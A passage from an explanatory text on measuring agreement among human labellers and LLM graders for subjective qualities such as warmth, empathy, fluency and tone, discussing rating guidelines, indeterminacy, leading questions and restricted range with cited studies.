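R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions' scores can predict. For eight of the nine questions, VIF was above 10, which means the other eight predicted more than 90% of the variation. The experts may have formed one impression of how supportive a response was and used it to answer nearly every question. Their kappa of 0.65 would then be evidence that they agreed about supportiveness in general, but little evidence that they agreed about validation in particular.

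People can disagree about whether a reply paraphrases what someone said, even though they can all see the words. In one Lend an Ear chat, someone describes a cycle of exhaustion and guilt, and the supporter answers, "I understand sometimes life gets hard". One rater could accept this as a loose paraphrase, and another could dismiss it as a platitude.

Comparisons between datasets are less reliable than comparisons within one. The experts agreed less on whether a supporter validated emotions (0.39) than on whether a response would make someone feel validated (0.65), which seems to contradict the visibility account. But the experts had more to weigh up for the first question, which was about chats with a median of 13 turns and 385 words. The second was about single responses to a story, and the story and response together had a median of 226 words.

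Even within a dataset, a median can hide who disagreed. On whether a reply conveyed understanding, two of the experts had a kappa of 0.62, higher than the median for the whole study, but the third expert's kappas with those two were 0.26 and 0.29. Much of the gap between 0.76 and 0.29 therefore comes from one person reading the question differently, and a short discussion of what counts as understanding might have narrowed it considerably.

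Raters agree more when a feature is visible because they are likely to use the same evidence. They can also agree because they use the same shortcut or because someone has told them what to count.

### Applying a set standard or giving a personal view

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much it helps to tell people what to count as hateful. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

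| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The whole gain in agreement came from the detailed guidelines. People asked about criteria agreed with each other as little as people asked about their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, so people who had only a short definition probably fell back on their own views.

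The figures imply that the rarer label made up about 20%, 20% and 17% of the answers in the three groups, so chance agreement was similar in all of them and prevalence doesn't explain this gain. No group received the detailed guidelines along with the personal question, so the experiment can't show whether the wording would have mattered when the guidelines were provided.

Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive, because it records what people believe, and the third prescriptive, because people apply one belief that someone has written down. They advise choosing between the two deliberately, since the choice determines what a disagreement means. If the shop asks Ana, Ben and Carla whether they personally find a reply warm, their disagreement shows how its customers' tastes probably differ. A disagreement about whether the reply meets the shop's definition of warm means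 that somebody made a mistake or that the definition has a gap.

High agreement under the prescriptive approach shows that people can apply the guidelines, but not that the guidelines are right. The people who write them may leave out views that matter, and no guidelines cover every case, so labellers fill the gaps with their own judgement. Still, anyone can read written guidelines and object to them, which is impossible when the standard exists only in the labellers' heads.

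### Is the feature there, or does it break a rule?

A shop that wants to block curt replies could ask labellers whether each reply is curt and then apply the rule itself, or it could ask them whether the reply breaks the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that these two kinds of question produce different verdicts.

They wrote four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure or a large dog. For each code, crowdworkers judged 2,000 images or short texts, with 20 people per item in each of two conditions:

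- In the descriptive condition, people said yes or no to each of the three features without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person said yes to any of them.
- In the normative condition, people read the rule and said yes or no to whether the item broke it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

Balagopalan and colleagues define "descriptive" differently from Röttger and colleagues. All the hate speech questions are descriptive by Balagopalan and colleagues' definition, because they ask what a post is like and not whether someone has broken a rule.

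The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes, although the two conditions should logically give the same result. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63.3% of the meals that had divided people in the descriptive condition.

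People who know the rule also know its purpose, which could change what they count as high skin exposure. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition in which people read about the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, before answering the feature questions. The resulting verdicts still differed from those of people who judged the rule. Asking about compliance instead of violation, or asking about the features before the verdict, made no significant difference.

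Their preferred explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Wrongly deciding that a dog's owner broke the rules is a more serious mistake than calling a medium-sized dog large.

Some of the gap may arise because the three feature questions gave each person three chances to produce a violation. If people wrongly say yes to each feature 5% of the time, independently, they will flag 14% of acceptable items. The study found that people reported 11 of the 12 features less often in the normative condition, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. In that condition, people chose features to justify a verdict, and someone who had found no violation had little reason to choose any.

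Agreement figures can miss this kind of shift. Suppose 60% of people say a dog is large, but only 40% say it breaks the rule against large dogs. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time on either question, even though the majority answer changes from yes to no. A shop that uses a grader to block replies should therefore get its reference labels by asking people whether they would block the reply. Labels for "is this curt?" could be just as consistent and still make a grader that blocks the right replies look too lenient.

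### When more than one answer is reasonable

A rater might think that "warm" and "not warm" are both fair descriptions of a reply. A yes-or-no question makes the rater pick one, and the label doesn't show that they would have accepted the other. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise within a single rater.

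A question that doesn't say how to break ties can make a grader look worse than it is. Suppose the labellers and the grader see 100 replies the same way, and all think that either yes or no is a reasonable answer for 30 of them. If the labellers answer yes in those 30 cases and the grader answers no, raw agreement is 70%, and the whole difference comes from how they break ties.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't show whether people disagree or each find both answers reasonable. Two replies might each get a yes on warmth from half of the labellers. For the first, half are sure it is warm and half are sure it is not. For the second, everyone finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. The labels split the same way however many people take part. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that forced choices reveal which sets of answers people find reasonable only if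 the options cover every such set.

One remedy is to ask raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Both replies would still be easy to label, but 50% of people would select only yes for the first and 50% only no, while everyone would select both for the second. The shop could then decide what to do with replies that are arguably cold. A simpler remedy is to add a third option, "maybe", and tell raters to use it when yes and no are both reasonable. "Maybe" differs from "cannot assess", which is for missing information.

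To see how much this matters for choosing a grader, Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial models on 11 tasks, including judging the toxicity of comments and the fluency of summaries. The models answered each item ten times in each format. When forced to choose, they broke ties very differently. On the fluency task, when a model rejected a summary, it would also have accepted the opposite answer 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

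The researchers then used each of several measures of agreement to pick the best grader, and tested how well the chosen graders did practical jobs such as filtering out toxic comments. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. When the comparison allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which adds a ninth model, reports a loss of up to 31% from choosing a grader by forced-choice agreement.

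These losses depend on an assumption about which other answers people would have accepted, because the datasets contained only their forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values based on what they had measured in the models. If people would seldom have accepted a second answer, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of answers instead of the majority, did almost as well as the proposed one. The gap became noticeable when 20% to 30% of the people who had given the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one.

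A team can measure whether real labellers reach that level on a given question. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to recover most of the benefit. Selecting all reasonable answers takes labellers more thought, though, so it may cost more per item.

### Leading questions

Wording can also push everyone towards the same answer. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, contrast "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", which presupposes that A is better, with a neutral question about how the two sentences compare in fluency. In their less obvious examples, the instructions mention that ending a sentence with a full stop is more formal than ending it with an exclamation mark, when only the researchers' own system always uses full stops, or they include sample sentences that happen to resemble that system's output.

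This is an opinion paper with invented examples, so it doesn't estimate how much such wording changes evaluation results. It does show that only eight of 51 papers from 2019 and 2020 that used people to evaluate generated text reported the questions asked, so readers usually can't check the wording.

A leading question can raise raw agreement while making the answers worse. Suppose two labellers find the sentences in each pair equally good and choose at random, so they agree half the time. If the wording makes each of them choose A 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa stays at zero because it corrects for the chance agreement that lopsided answers produce, but it does not show that A's share of wins has risen from 50% to 80%. A team can test for this bias by giving half of its labellers the same question with A and B swapped, and can test a model grader the same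 way.

### Splitting a broad question into checks

Developers often replace a broad question with several narrow ones that raters can answer yes or no. When Ana, Ben and Carla rated the warmth of the four replies from the start, Ana looked for thanks, Ben for an apology and Carla for an offer of further help, and the three never all agreed. If the shop had asked separately whether each reply contained thanks, an apology and an offer of help, they would have given identical answers to all 12 questions.

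The shop still needs to turn the answers into a verdict, and the result depends on the rule it chooses.

| What the reply contains | Any one of the three | At least two | All three | Majority on warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks, offer of help | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Apology, exclamation mark | yes | no | no | no |
| Thanks, apology | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Apology, offer of help, exclamation mark | yes | yes | no | yes |

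Requiring at least two of the three features reproduces the majority's verdicts exactly, because each labeller wanted a different one and the rule counts their votes. The match therefore reveals nothing new about warmth. The labellers' disagreement is now about the rule, so the shop has to settle it once instead of on every reply. That is an improvement if someone does settle it rather than accepting the software's default.

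A controlled experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues shows how a careless rule for combining answers can make verdicts too harsh. Their descriptive condition split a judgement into three yes-or-no checks and counted a violation if any one of the three was met, which produced harsher verdicts than people's direct judgements. The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on either the combined checks or the direct judgements, and tested both on direct judgements. Those trained on the combined checks were less accurate and found more false violations. Their average loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing at least half of the training data.

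These were small classifiers trained on labels, so the size of the effect may differ for a large model that works from a written rubric. But the combination rule poses the same problem for any grader, because a more accurate one would only reproduce the harsh verdicts more faithfully.

Splitting a question into parts doesn't guarantee more agreement. Empathetic Dialogues uses a single question for empathy, on which the experts' median kappa was 0.53. EPITOME splits empathy into three parts, and the medians there were 0.76 for exploring the other person's experiences, 0.53 for expressing warmth or concern, and 0.29 for conveying understanding. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low agreement on Empathetic Dialogues partly to its single empathy question, but low agreement on two other questions, about relevance and fluency, brought down the dataset's figures. The two datasets contain different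 conversations, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that splitting often isolates the parts people can judge consistently and leaves the difficulty concentrated in the rest.

People agree on every check in a set less often than they agree on a single check, because small disagreements add up. Two people's final verdicts may still match when their separate answers differ, because they can fail the same reply for different reasons.

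A team can choose the rule from evidence by asking some labellers whether they would call each reply warm, and asking others to go through the checks on the same development items. The team then looks for the combination of checks that best reproduces the direct verdicts, and tests it on held-out items. If no combination comes close, the checks have left something out.

### Narrower versions of "has a warm tone"

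The shop can narrow its question about tone in many ways. Ana, Ben and Carla would probably give the answers below for the kettle reply, which thanks the customer and offers more help but never mentions the cracked lid.

| Question | Likely answers | What the question loses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply thank the customer? | All yes | Whether the thanks are more than a formula |
| Does the reply apologise for the cracked lid? | All no | Every other kind of warmth |
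| Does the reply offer further help? | All yes | Whether the offer sounds willing or grudging |
| Is the reply free of rude or blaming remarks? | All yes | The difference between a neutral reply and a warm one |
| Does the reply meet the shop's written definition of warm? | Nearly always the same | Whatever the definition leaves out |
| Does the tone break the shop's rules? | Mostly no | Replies that are rather cold but not bad enough to condemn |
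| Would this customer feel cared for? | Divided | Very little, but the labellers have to guess at someone else's feelings |

The first three questions are about visible features, and a reply can easily satisfy each one without being warm. The reply "Thank you for your message. We are sorry. Contact us again if necessary." passes all but possibly the second, and Ana might still find it cold.

The fourth question works well for catching severe failures but poorly for comparing two language models that are always polite, because nearly every answer will be yes.

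Only the last question is still about the effect on the customer, which is presumably why the shop cares about tone. For that question, the shop also has the unusual option of asking the customer.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

The main objection to narrowing a question is that agreement can rise because the question has become trivial. Everyone would agree on whether a reply contains the word "sorry", and a program could check it for free, but the answer might have little to do with what the shop wants to know.

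Test theory offers a way to weigh the gain against the loss. Suppose the shop's real interest is how customers feel about a reply. Let ρ be the correlation between those feelings and a perfect, noise-free answer to the labellers' question, and let R be the reliability of the labellers' actual answers. If the noise in their answers is unrelated to the customers' feelings, then

correlation of the labels with customers' feelings = ρ × √R

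A broad question about warmth might have a ρ of 0.9 but a reliability of 0.3 for one labeller, while a narrow question about apologies might have a ρ of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.9.

| Labels per reply | Broad question | Narrow question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 5, averaged | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The broad question is better even with one labeller, although its answers are far less consistent. With one labeller, the narrow question would be better only if its ρ were above about 0.52. Averaging five labels makes the broad question much better still, but does almost nothing for the narrow one, because it measures the wrong thing. The numbers are invented, but in general a team that can collect several labels per item has less reason to choose a less meaningful question because people answer it more consistently.

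In the empathy study, the people who had shared their stories in the Perceived Empathy dataset also rated how the responses made them feel, on six of the nine questions. The experts agreed with one another on these six, with median kappas from 0.55 to 0.65, but their median kappa with the people who had shared the stories was only 0.11. The crowdworkers, whose answers Kumar and colleagues considered unreliable because they differed from the experts', agreed more with those people, with a median kappa of 0.33.

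The experts agreed with each other about how someone would feel, but their scores had little connection with what that person reported. This weakens any claim that expert agreement makes a good benchmark for these questions, because a grader that matched the experts perfectly would also have a kappa of about 0.11 with the people it was meant to judge for.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd's advantage may be artificial. Recipients mostly rated the responses 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness, and crowdworkers also tended to score higher than experts. Weighted kappa counts differences in level as disagreement, so two generous groups will agree better than a generous group and a strict one, even if neither generous group can tell which responses helped more. A rank correlation would show whether the crowd's ranking of the responses was also closer than the experts' to the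 recipients' ranking.

If the crowd had no such advantage, the experts' low kappa would still need explaining. The experts may have been stricter, or they may have judged whether a response followed good practice, such as asking before giving advice. Someone training counsellors would want to measure good practice, but that requires a different question from "how would this make the discloser feel?"

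The shop could use customers' own ratings to choose between a broad question and a narrow one. It could send customers a short survey after each reply, have labellers answer both questions about the same replies, and see which answers better predict the ratings. Customers' ratings are noisy too, and those who respond may be unusual, so the correlations will be low for both questions. Comparing them is still informative because the same noise affects both.

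## Tone, naturalness and other subjective dimensions

Few teams can ask customers how each reply made them feel, so most rely on labellers to judge tone. Five recent studies measured agreement separately on dimensions such as tone, style and naturalness. Agreement ranged from almost none to nearly perfect, although people often assume that neither labellers nor model graders can agree on these dimensions.

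### Agreement by dimension

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) altered the internal activity of language models during writing to push the text towards positive sentiment, sports or a particular level of formality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled each text's sentiment, topic and formality, and scored its fluency from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it read naturally, as if written by a person. Two of the researchers checked 100 texts and marked whether they accepted each label.

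In *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-5.5 scored 30 responses that models had tailored to the interests of particular social media users. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how users test models informally and judge them by feel. In their study, six graduate students chose which of two answers to a coding question better suited a described user, either a beginner or an advanced developer.

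Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave models roles such as cardiologist, then had three people and a Qwen3.5 model answer the same yes-or-no checklists about the responses. One checklist covered register, the level of formality and specialist vocabulary that suits a task and its audience. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had four people and GPT-5 score 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective).

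| Dimension | Study | Between people | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Zhou and colleagues | 98% | 99% |
| Topic | Zhou and colleagues | 95% | 97% |
| Formality | Zhou and colleagues | 87% | 89% |
| Fluency | Zhou and colleagues | 66% | 73% |
| Fluency | Zhang and colleagues | alpha 0.79 | Spearman 0.76 |
| Fit of tone and style | Itzhak and colleagues | kappa 0.94 | kappa 0.75 |
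| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Itzhak and colleagues | kappa 0.03 | kappa 0.03 |
| Register | Ji and colleagues | weak, no figure | kappa 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Consistency of style | Ji and colleagues | weak, no figure | kappa 0.06 to 0.51 |
| Subjectivity | Gailit and colleagues | Pearson 0.53 to 0.68 | Pearson 0.60 to 0.80 |

The studies used different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly, but the rankings within each study show that how subjective a dimension sounds doesn't reliably predict how consistently people judge it. Fluency was the least consistent of four dimensions in Zhou and colleagues' study but the most consistent of three in Zhang and colleagues'. Fit of tone and style was the most consistent of the seven dimensions that Itzhak and colleagues tested.

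The percentages from Zhou and colleagues are probably too high, because the two researchers saw the grader's labels before judging. Judging from the figures, each rejected only one sentiment label out of 100, and not the same one, which gives 98% agreement and a kappa of −0.01. They might have agreed less if they had labelled the texts from scratch. The figure for formality was also high, but people accepted 99% of the grader's "formal" labels and only 55% of its "informal" ones.

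Agreement on fluency was harder to reach because it had five possible scores, while the other dimensions had at most three labels. People accepted at least 78% of the grader's extreme fluency scores, but only 55% of its 3s. On this scale, a 3 means partially fluent with some awkwardness or repetition, and a 4 means mostly fluent with minor issues, so reasonable people could easily differ by a point. The grader's 73% doesn't show that it outperformed the people, at 66%, because the 73% measures its agreement with a verdict the two researchers reached after discussion.

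The kappa of 0.94 between students for tone is very uncertain because the 15 possible pairs of students had only 35 comparisons in common, or two or three per pair. The 0.75 between students and graders is less uncertain, with about eight comparisons per pair. Itzhak and colleagues had also removed comparisons on which the graders disagreed too much about the overall winner, which probably left the easier ones. The agreement on tone is still evidence that tone isn't always hard to judge, because the same students had a kappa of only 0.20 for clarity on the same answers.

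For consistency of style, the three people's kappas with the grader were 0.51, 0.25 and 0.06. Each person was compared with the same grader verdicts, so the spread must come from differences between the people.

### Three causes of low agreement

Ana, Ben and Carla could disagree about the tone of the shop's replies for three reasons, apart from ordinary slips.

Labellers may disagree about tone because they hold different standards. Suppose a shop asks two labellers, Ana and Ben, whether its replies to customers are warm. Even if the shop explains that a warm reply is one that would make them feel cared for, Ben would still want an apology when Ana would not.

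"Natural" can mean grammatical, idiomatic or likely to have been written by a person. If labellers are asked only whether a reply sounds natural, without a definition, each has to choose a meaning and may choose a different one the next week.

The replies may barely differ. If all of them are about equally warm, small errors of judgement decide which gets the higher score.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
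|---|---|---|
| Labellers hold different standards | They repeat their own answers, and a definition doesn't bring them together | Decide whose standard counts, or report how the answers split |
| The word is undefined | Agreement rises when labellers get a definition | Keep the definition and check that it captures what matters |
| The outputs barely differ | Agreement rises when the sample includes clearly worse outputs | Collect more labels per output, or stop comparing on this dimension |

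Statisticians call the third cause restricted range. Suppose the variance of the labellers' errors is 0.5, and the variance of the replies' true warmth is 1.0. One labeller's reliability is then 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.67. If the shop switches to a model whose replies are all fairly warm, the true variance might fall to 0.1, and reliability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17.

The labellers are as careful as before, and two of them still typically differ by about one point, but a point is now large compared with the differences between replies. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the shop would need ten labellers per reply to get back to a reliability of 0.67.

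### Which results restricted range could explain

Most text from current models is fluent and polite, so restricted range probably affects many evaluations of fluency and tone. The best data for testing this come from mental-health support. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 conversations and collected responses to them from nine language models and from people. Three experts with psychiatric training and four model graders scored the responses from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. The researchers averaged the scores by source, then calculated how consistently each model grader and the experts ranked the sources.

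The table below is based on their results. The first column of figures is the standard deviation of the average scores the experts gave the nine models. The other two are averages over the four graders.

| Attribute | Spread between models | Consistency with experts (ICC) | Mean squared error on single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
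| Guidance | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Empathy | 0.30 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Understanding | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Relevance | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Safety | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Consistency was lowest on the attributes where the models differed least. Across the seven attributes, the rank correlation between consistency and the spread of the models' scores is about 0.79. Safety had the closest match between graders' and experts' scores for single responses, but the worst match between their rankings of the models. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, which left little difference to rank them by.

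Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance may require expertise that current models lack. Restricted range is at least as good an explanation, but it doesn't show that the graders are reliable, since a grader that gave every response a 5 for safety would also have a small error. Only a sample with more unsafe responses could show whether the graders recognise them.

The study only partly supports the idea that practical advice is easy to judge and feelings are hard. It reports strong reliability for guidance and reduced precision for empathy, and absolute agreement was higher for guidance, with an average ICC of 0.70 compared with 0.41 for empathy. But the graders ranked the models on empathy about as consistently as on guidance (0.87 and 0.88), and their errors on single responses were about equally large.

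Two things lowered the figure for empathy. The graders scored empathy an average of 0.69 points higher than the experts did, compared with 0.49 points for guidance. The models also differed less in empathy, so scoring too high lowers the figure more. The confidence intervals for empathy were wider too, so the ranking is less certain. All these figures are for averages over many conversations, and they don't show how well a grader can judge the empathy of one response.

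Restricted range may also have affected the persona study. Ji and colleagues report that models scored high on register and consistency of style and lower on persona embodiment, meaning how fully a response reflects the assigned role. Agreement was low only on the two high-scoring dimensions, as restricted range would predict, but vague criteria could also explain the low agreement.

Restricted range can't explain every case of low agreement. Zhou and colleagues found 66% agreement even though they deliberately chose texts from all five levels of fluency. The 2007 translation study found low agreement on fluency before models were fluent. Restricted range also can't explain why the experts and crowdworkers who rated the SummEval summaries disagreed with each other, because the ratings within each panel were reliable.

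In *SocialPersona*, the models' average fluency scores from GPT-5.5 ranged from 2.97 to 4.32, which was enough variation to make high agreement possible. But the averages for coverage of the user's interests varied even more, from 0.88 to 2.56, and people agreed less about coverage, with an alpha of 0.65. A more likely reason than the spread of scores is that coverage takes more work to judge, because a reader has to compare the response with a whole profile of interests but can notice clumsy writing from the response alone. With only 30 responses, the ranking of the dimensions by agreement could also be partly luck.

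### Does a stated target help?

A label such as "good tone" leaves raters to choose their own standard, while "suits a beginner" or "sounds like a cardiologist" gives them one. Ji and colleagues think this is why their grader agreed so well with people on persona embodiment, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.83. The students' agreement on fit of tone is consistent with this explanation, because they were judging tone for a described user.

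The details of both studies weaken this explanation. In the persona study, the checklists for register and consistency of style also came from requests that stated the persona, yet agreement on them was low, so having a target can't explain why persona embodiment differed from them. It may be easier to write specific checks for a cardiologist's priorities than for a cardiologist's register.

The students likewise had a description of the user for every dimension, but it did not help them agree on anthropomorphism, or on which answer took less mental effort to follow, where their kappa was 0.01. The description may have worked for tone because the students could judge tone largely by the length and detail of an answer, which are easy to see. The beginner wanted detailed explanations, and the advanced developer wanted concise, technical answers.

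Itzhak and colleagues also rewrote some of the coding questions to include the user's needs and preferences. The students still had the description of the user, but agreement on tone fell sharply.

| Fit of tone and style | Ordinary questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Between students (kappa) | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Students with graders (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Between graders (kappa) | 0.78 | 0.64 |

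The researchers blame the difficulty of the task. The rewritten questions led to longer answers, and some students admitted skimming them and relying on shortcuts. Restricted range could also have contributed. When the question asks for a concise answer, both models are likely to give one, and the difference in tone that made the choice easy disappears. There were also fewer rewritten questions than ordinary ones, with only 24 comparisons shared among the 15 pairs of students, so the figures may mostly be noise.

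None of these studies gave some raters a target and withheld it from others. The closest controlled evidence is the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which only detailed guidelines raised agreement. Together, the results suggest that a target helps when it specifies what raters should look for and the outputs differ in that respect. The shop could test this by asking half of its labellers whether a reply is warm and the other half whether it matches the tone of three sample replies from its style guide.

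### Do models vary for the same reasons as people?

A grader can agree with people about as well as they agree with one another while basing its scores on different things. In the Estonian study, annotators' scores had an average correlation of about 0.61 with one another, and GPT-5's correlations with individual annotators were similar or higher. With that much disagreement among annotators, even a grader that captured their shared opinion perfectly would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.78 with a typical annotator.

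GPT-5 and the annotators differed most on two kinds of text. GPT-5 gave high subjectivity scores to news stories full of quotations, while people treated the quotations as reports of what someone else had said. The largest gap, 70 points, was for one of these stories. People gave high scores to forum and blog posts with slang and emoticons, but GPT-5's scores depended more on the content and were lower.

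Gailit and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can't yet replace people for this task, especially in linguistic research. That is fair, but the annotators were not right in both cases. The instructions defined a subjective text as one that expresses its author's opinions. GPT-5 was wrong about the quotations by this definition, since the opinions belonged to the people quoted. But slang isn't an opinion, so GPT-5 may have followed the definition more closely than the annotators did. Its prompt also told it not to lower a score because a text lacked emotion, an instruction the annotators did not receive.

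People and GPT-5 were inconsistent in different ways too. One annotator gave more than 60% of the texts a score of exactly 0 or 100, while the others used the middle of the scale more. Another annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective. The scores from GPT-5's three runs had correlations of about 0.98 and never differed by more than 40 points on any text. The biggest differences were mostly on narratives, such as a folk legend. On 220 of the 1,000 texts, one of the first three annotators gave a score more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Running GPT-5 several times would therefore not reproduce the range of opinions in a group of people.

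Using several different graders doesn't correct a bias they all share. All four graders in the mental-health study scored empathy higher than the experts did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points, so averaging their scores would leave most of the error.

The rewritten coding questions seem to be a more extreme case. The graders agreed perfectly with one another about which answer was better overall (kappa 1.00), but their kappa with the students was −0.06. Much of this contrast is an artefact, because the researchers had kept only comparisons on which the graders largely agreed. Over the full set, the graders' kappa with one another was just 0.39. The students also disagreed with one another (kappa −0.17), so no grader could have matched them well. These results are a good reason not to treat agreement between graders as a sign of accuracy, but they are weak evidence that the graders were wrong.

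Graders can also disagree about whether an effect is positive or negative. Ji and colleagues had four graders from different companies score the same 200 pairs of responses, written with and without a persona. All four scored the expert content as deeper with the persona. Two graders scored the model about 0.1 points higher with the persona for keeping to its earlier commitments during a conversation, while the other two scored it 0.40 and 0.45 points lower. A team using only one of these graders would not have known that its conclusion depended on which one it chose.

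### What to do with the disagreement

One option is to treat disagreement as noise and average the scores. Gailit and colleagues told their annotators that no text had a single correct score and that the study would use the average. One person's score has a reliability of about 0.61, which rises to about 0.86 for the average of four, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

There is evidence that much of the disagreement in this study was noise. Four months after the first round, two of the annotators rescored 250 texts, most of which had divided the group. The correlation between annotators on these texts had been at most 0.24. In the second round it was 0.68, slightly higher than the same two people's 0.63 on the full dataset. Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers had picked texts with unusually large gaps between scores, and accidental gaps don't recur. But the gaps would have remained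 if fixed differences between these two people had caused them. The annotator who favoured 0 and 100 did not take part, so the result may not hold for the whole group.

Averaging ratings can hide real splits, such as when half of a shop's customers find a reply delightful and half find it intrusive. Because the shop has to send everybody the same reply, it can still use the average to choose between two models if the worst outcome is mild disappointment, but not if a few very annoyed customers cost it more than many pleased ones bring in.

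A second option is to keep all the labels and use the disagreement between them as information. Gailit and colleagues argue against discarding the texts that divided people, because these may show what makes subjectivity hard to judge. A grader could then predict the share of people who would find a reply warm, instead of giving one verdict. For the shop, a prediction that 40% of customers would find a reply cold is more useful than "yes, warm".

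Estimating the split takes many more labels. If half of all customers would find a reply warm, the share of labellers who call it warm has a standard error of 29 percentage points with three labellers and 10 points with 25. A team also has to repeat some items to see which splits persist, since many of the large gaps in the Estonian study did not persist.

The third option is to stop judging graders on these dimensions by their agreement with people. If a question has no single right answer, high agreement mainly shows that the grader matches the preferences of those particular labellers. The team could instead test whether the grader's tone score falls when someone rewrites a friendly reply to be curt, and stays the same when only the order number changes. The team could also compare the scores with outcomes, such as whether customers complain.

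In the steering study, Zhou and colleagues varied how strongly they pushed text towards a property and compared Claude's labels with those of separate, smaller classifiers. Across these settings, the rank correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.92 for topic, 0.87 for sentiment and 0.83 for formality or informality. Claude therefore responded to changes in the text much as the independent classifiers did.

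Two automated measures can share a mistake, though. When researchers in the same study tried to make one model more formal using features learned from news and government text, it repeated phrases about the president of the Senate. A measure that relied on official-sounding vocabulary might have scored this output as formal. Someone has to read the text to see that it isn't formal writing in any useful sense.

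People are therefore still needed to define each dimension and to check that the tests capture it. The third option is more convincing as an addition to human labels than as a replacement. It is most useful when the available labellers poorly represent the people whose views matter. In Kumar and colleagues' study, for example, experts agreed with one another about empathy but not with the people who had shared their stories.

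Some researchers make weaker claims where people can't reproduce the labels. Ji and colleagues used their scores for expert depth and completeness in statistical comparisons, but only described the results for register and consistency of style. If everyone did this, evaluations would cover only the properties that are easy to agree on, and a model could become colder or more stilted without any reported score changing. A team that cares about tone can reduce that risk by finding out which of the three causes of the disagreement is responsible, since it can fix a vague word or a sample of near-identical replies.
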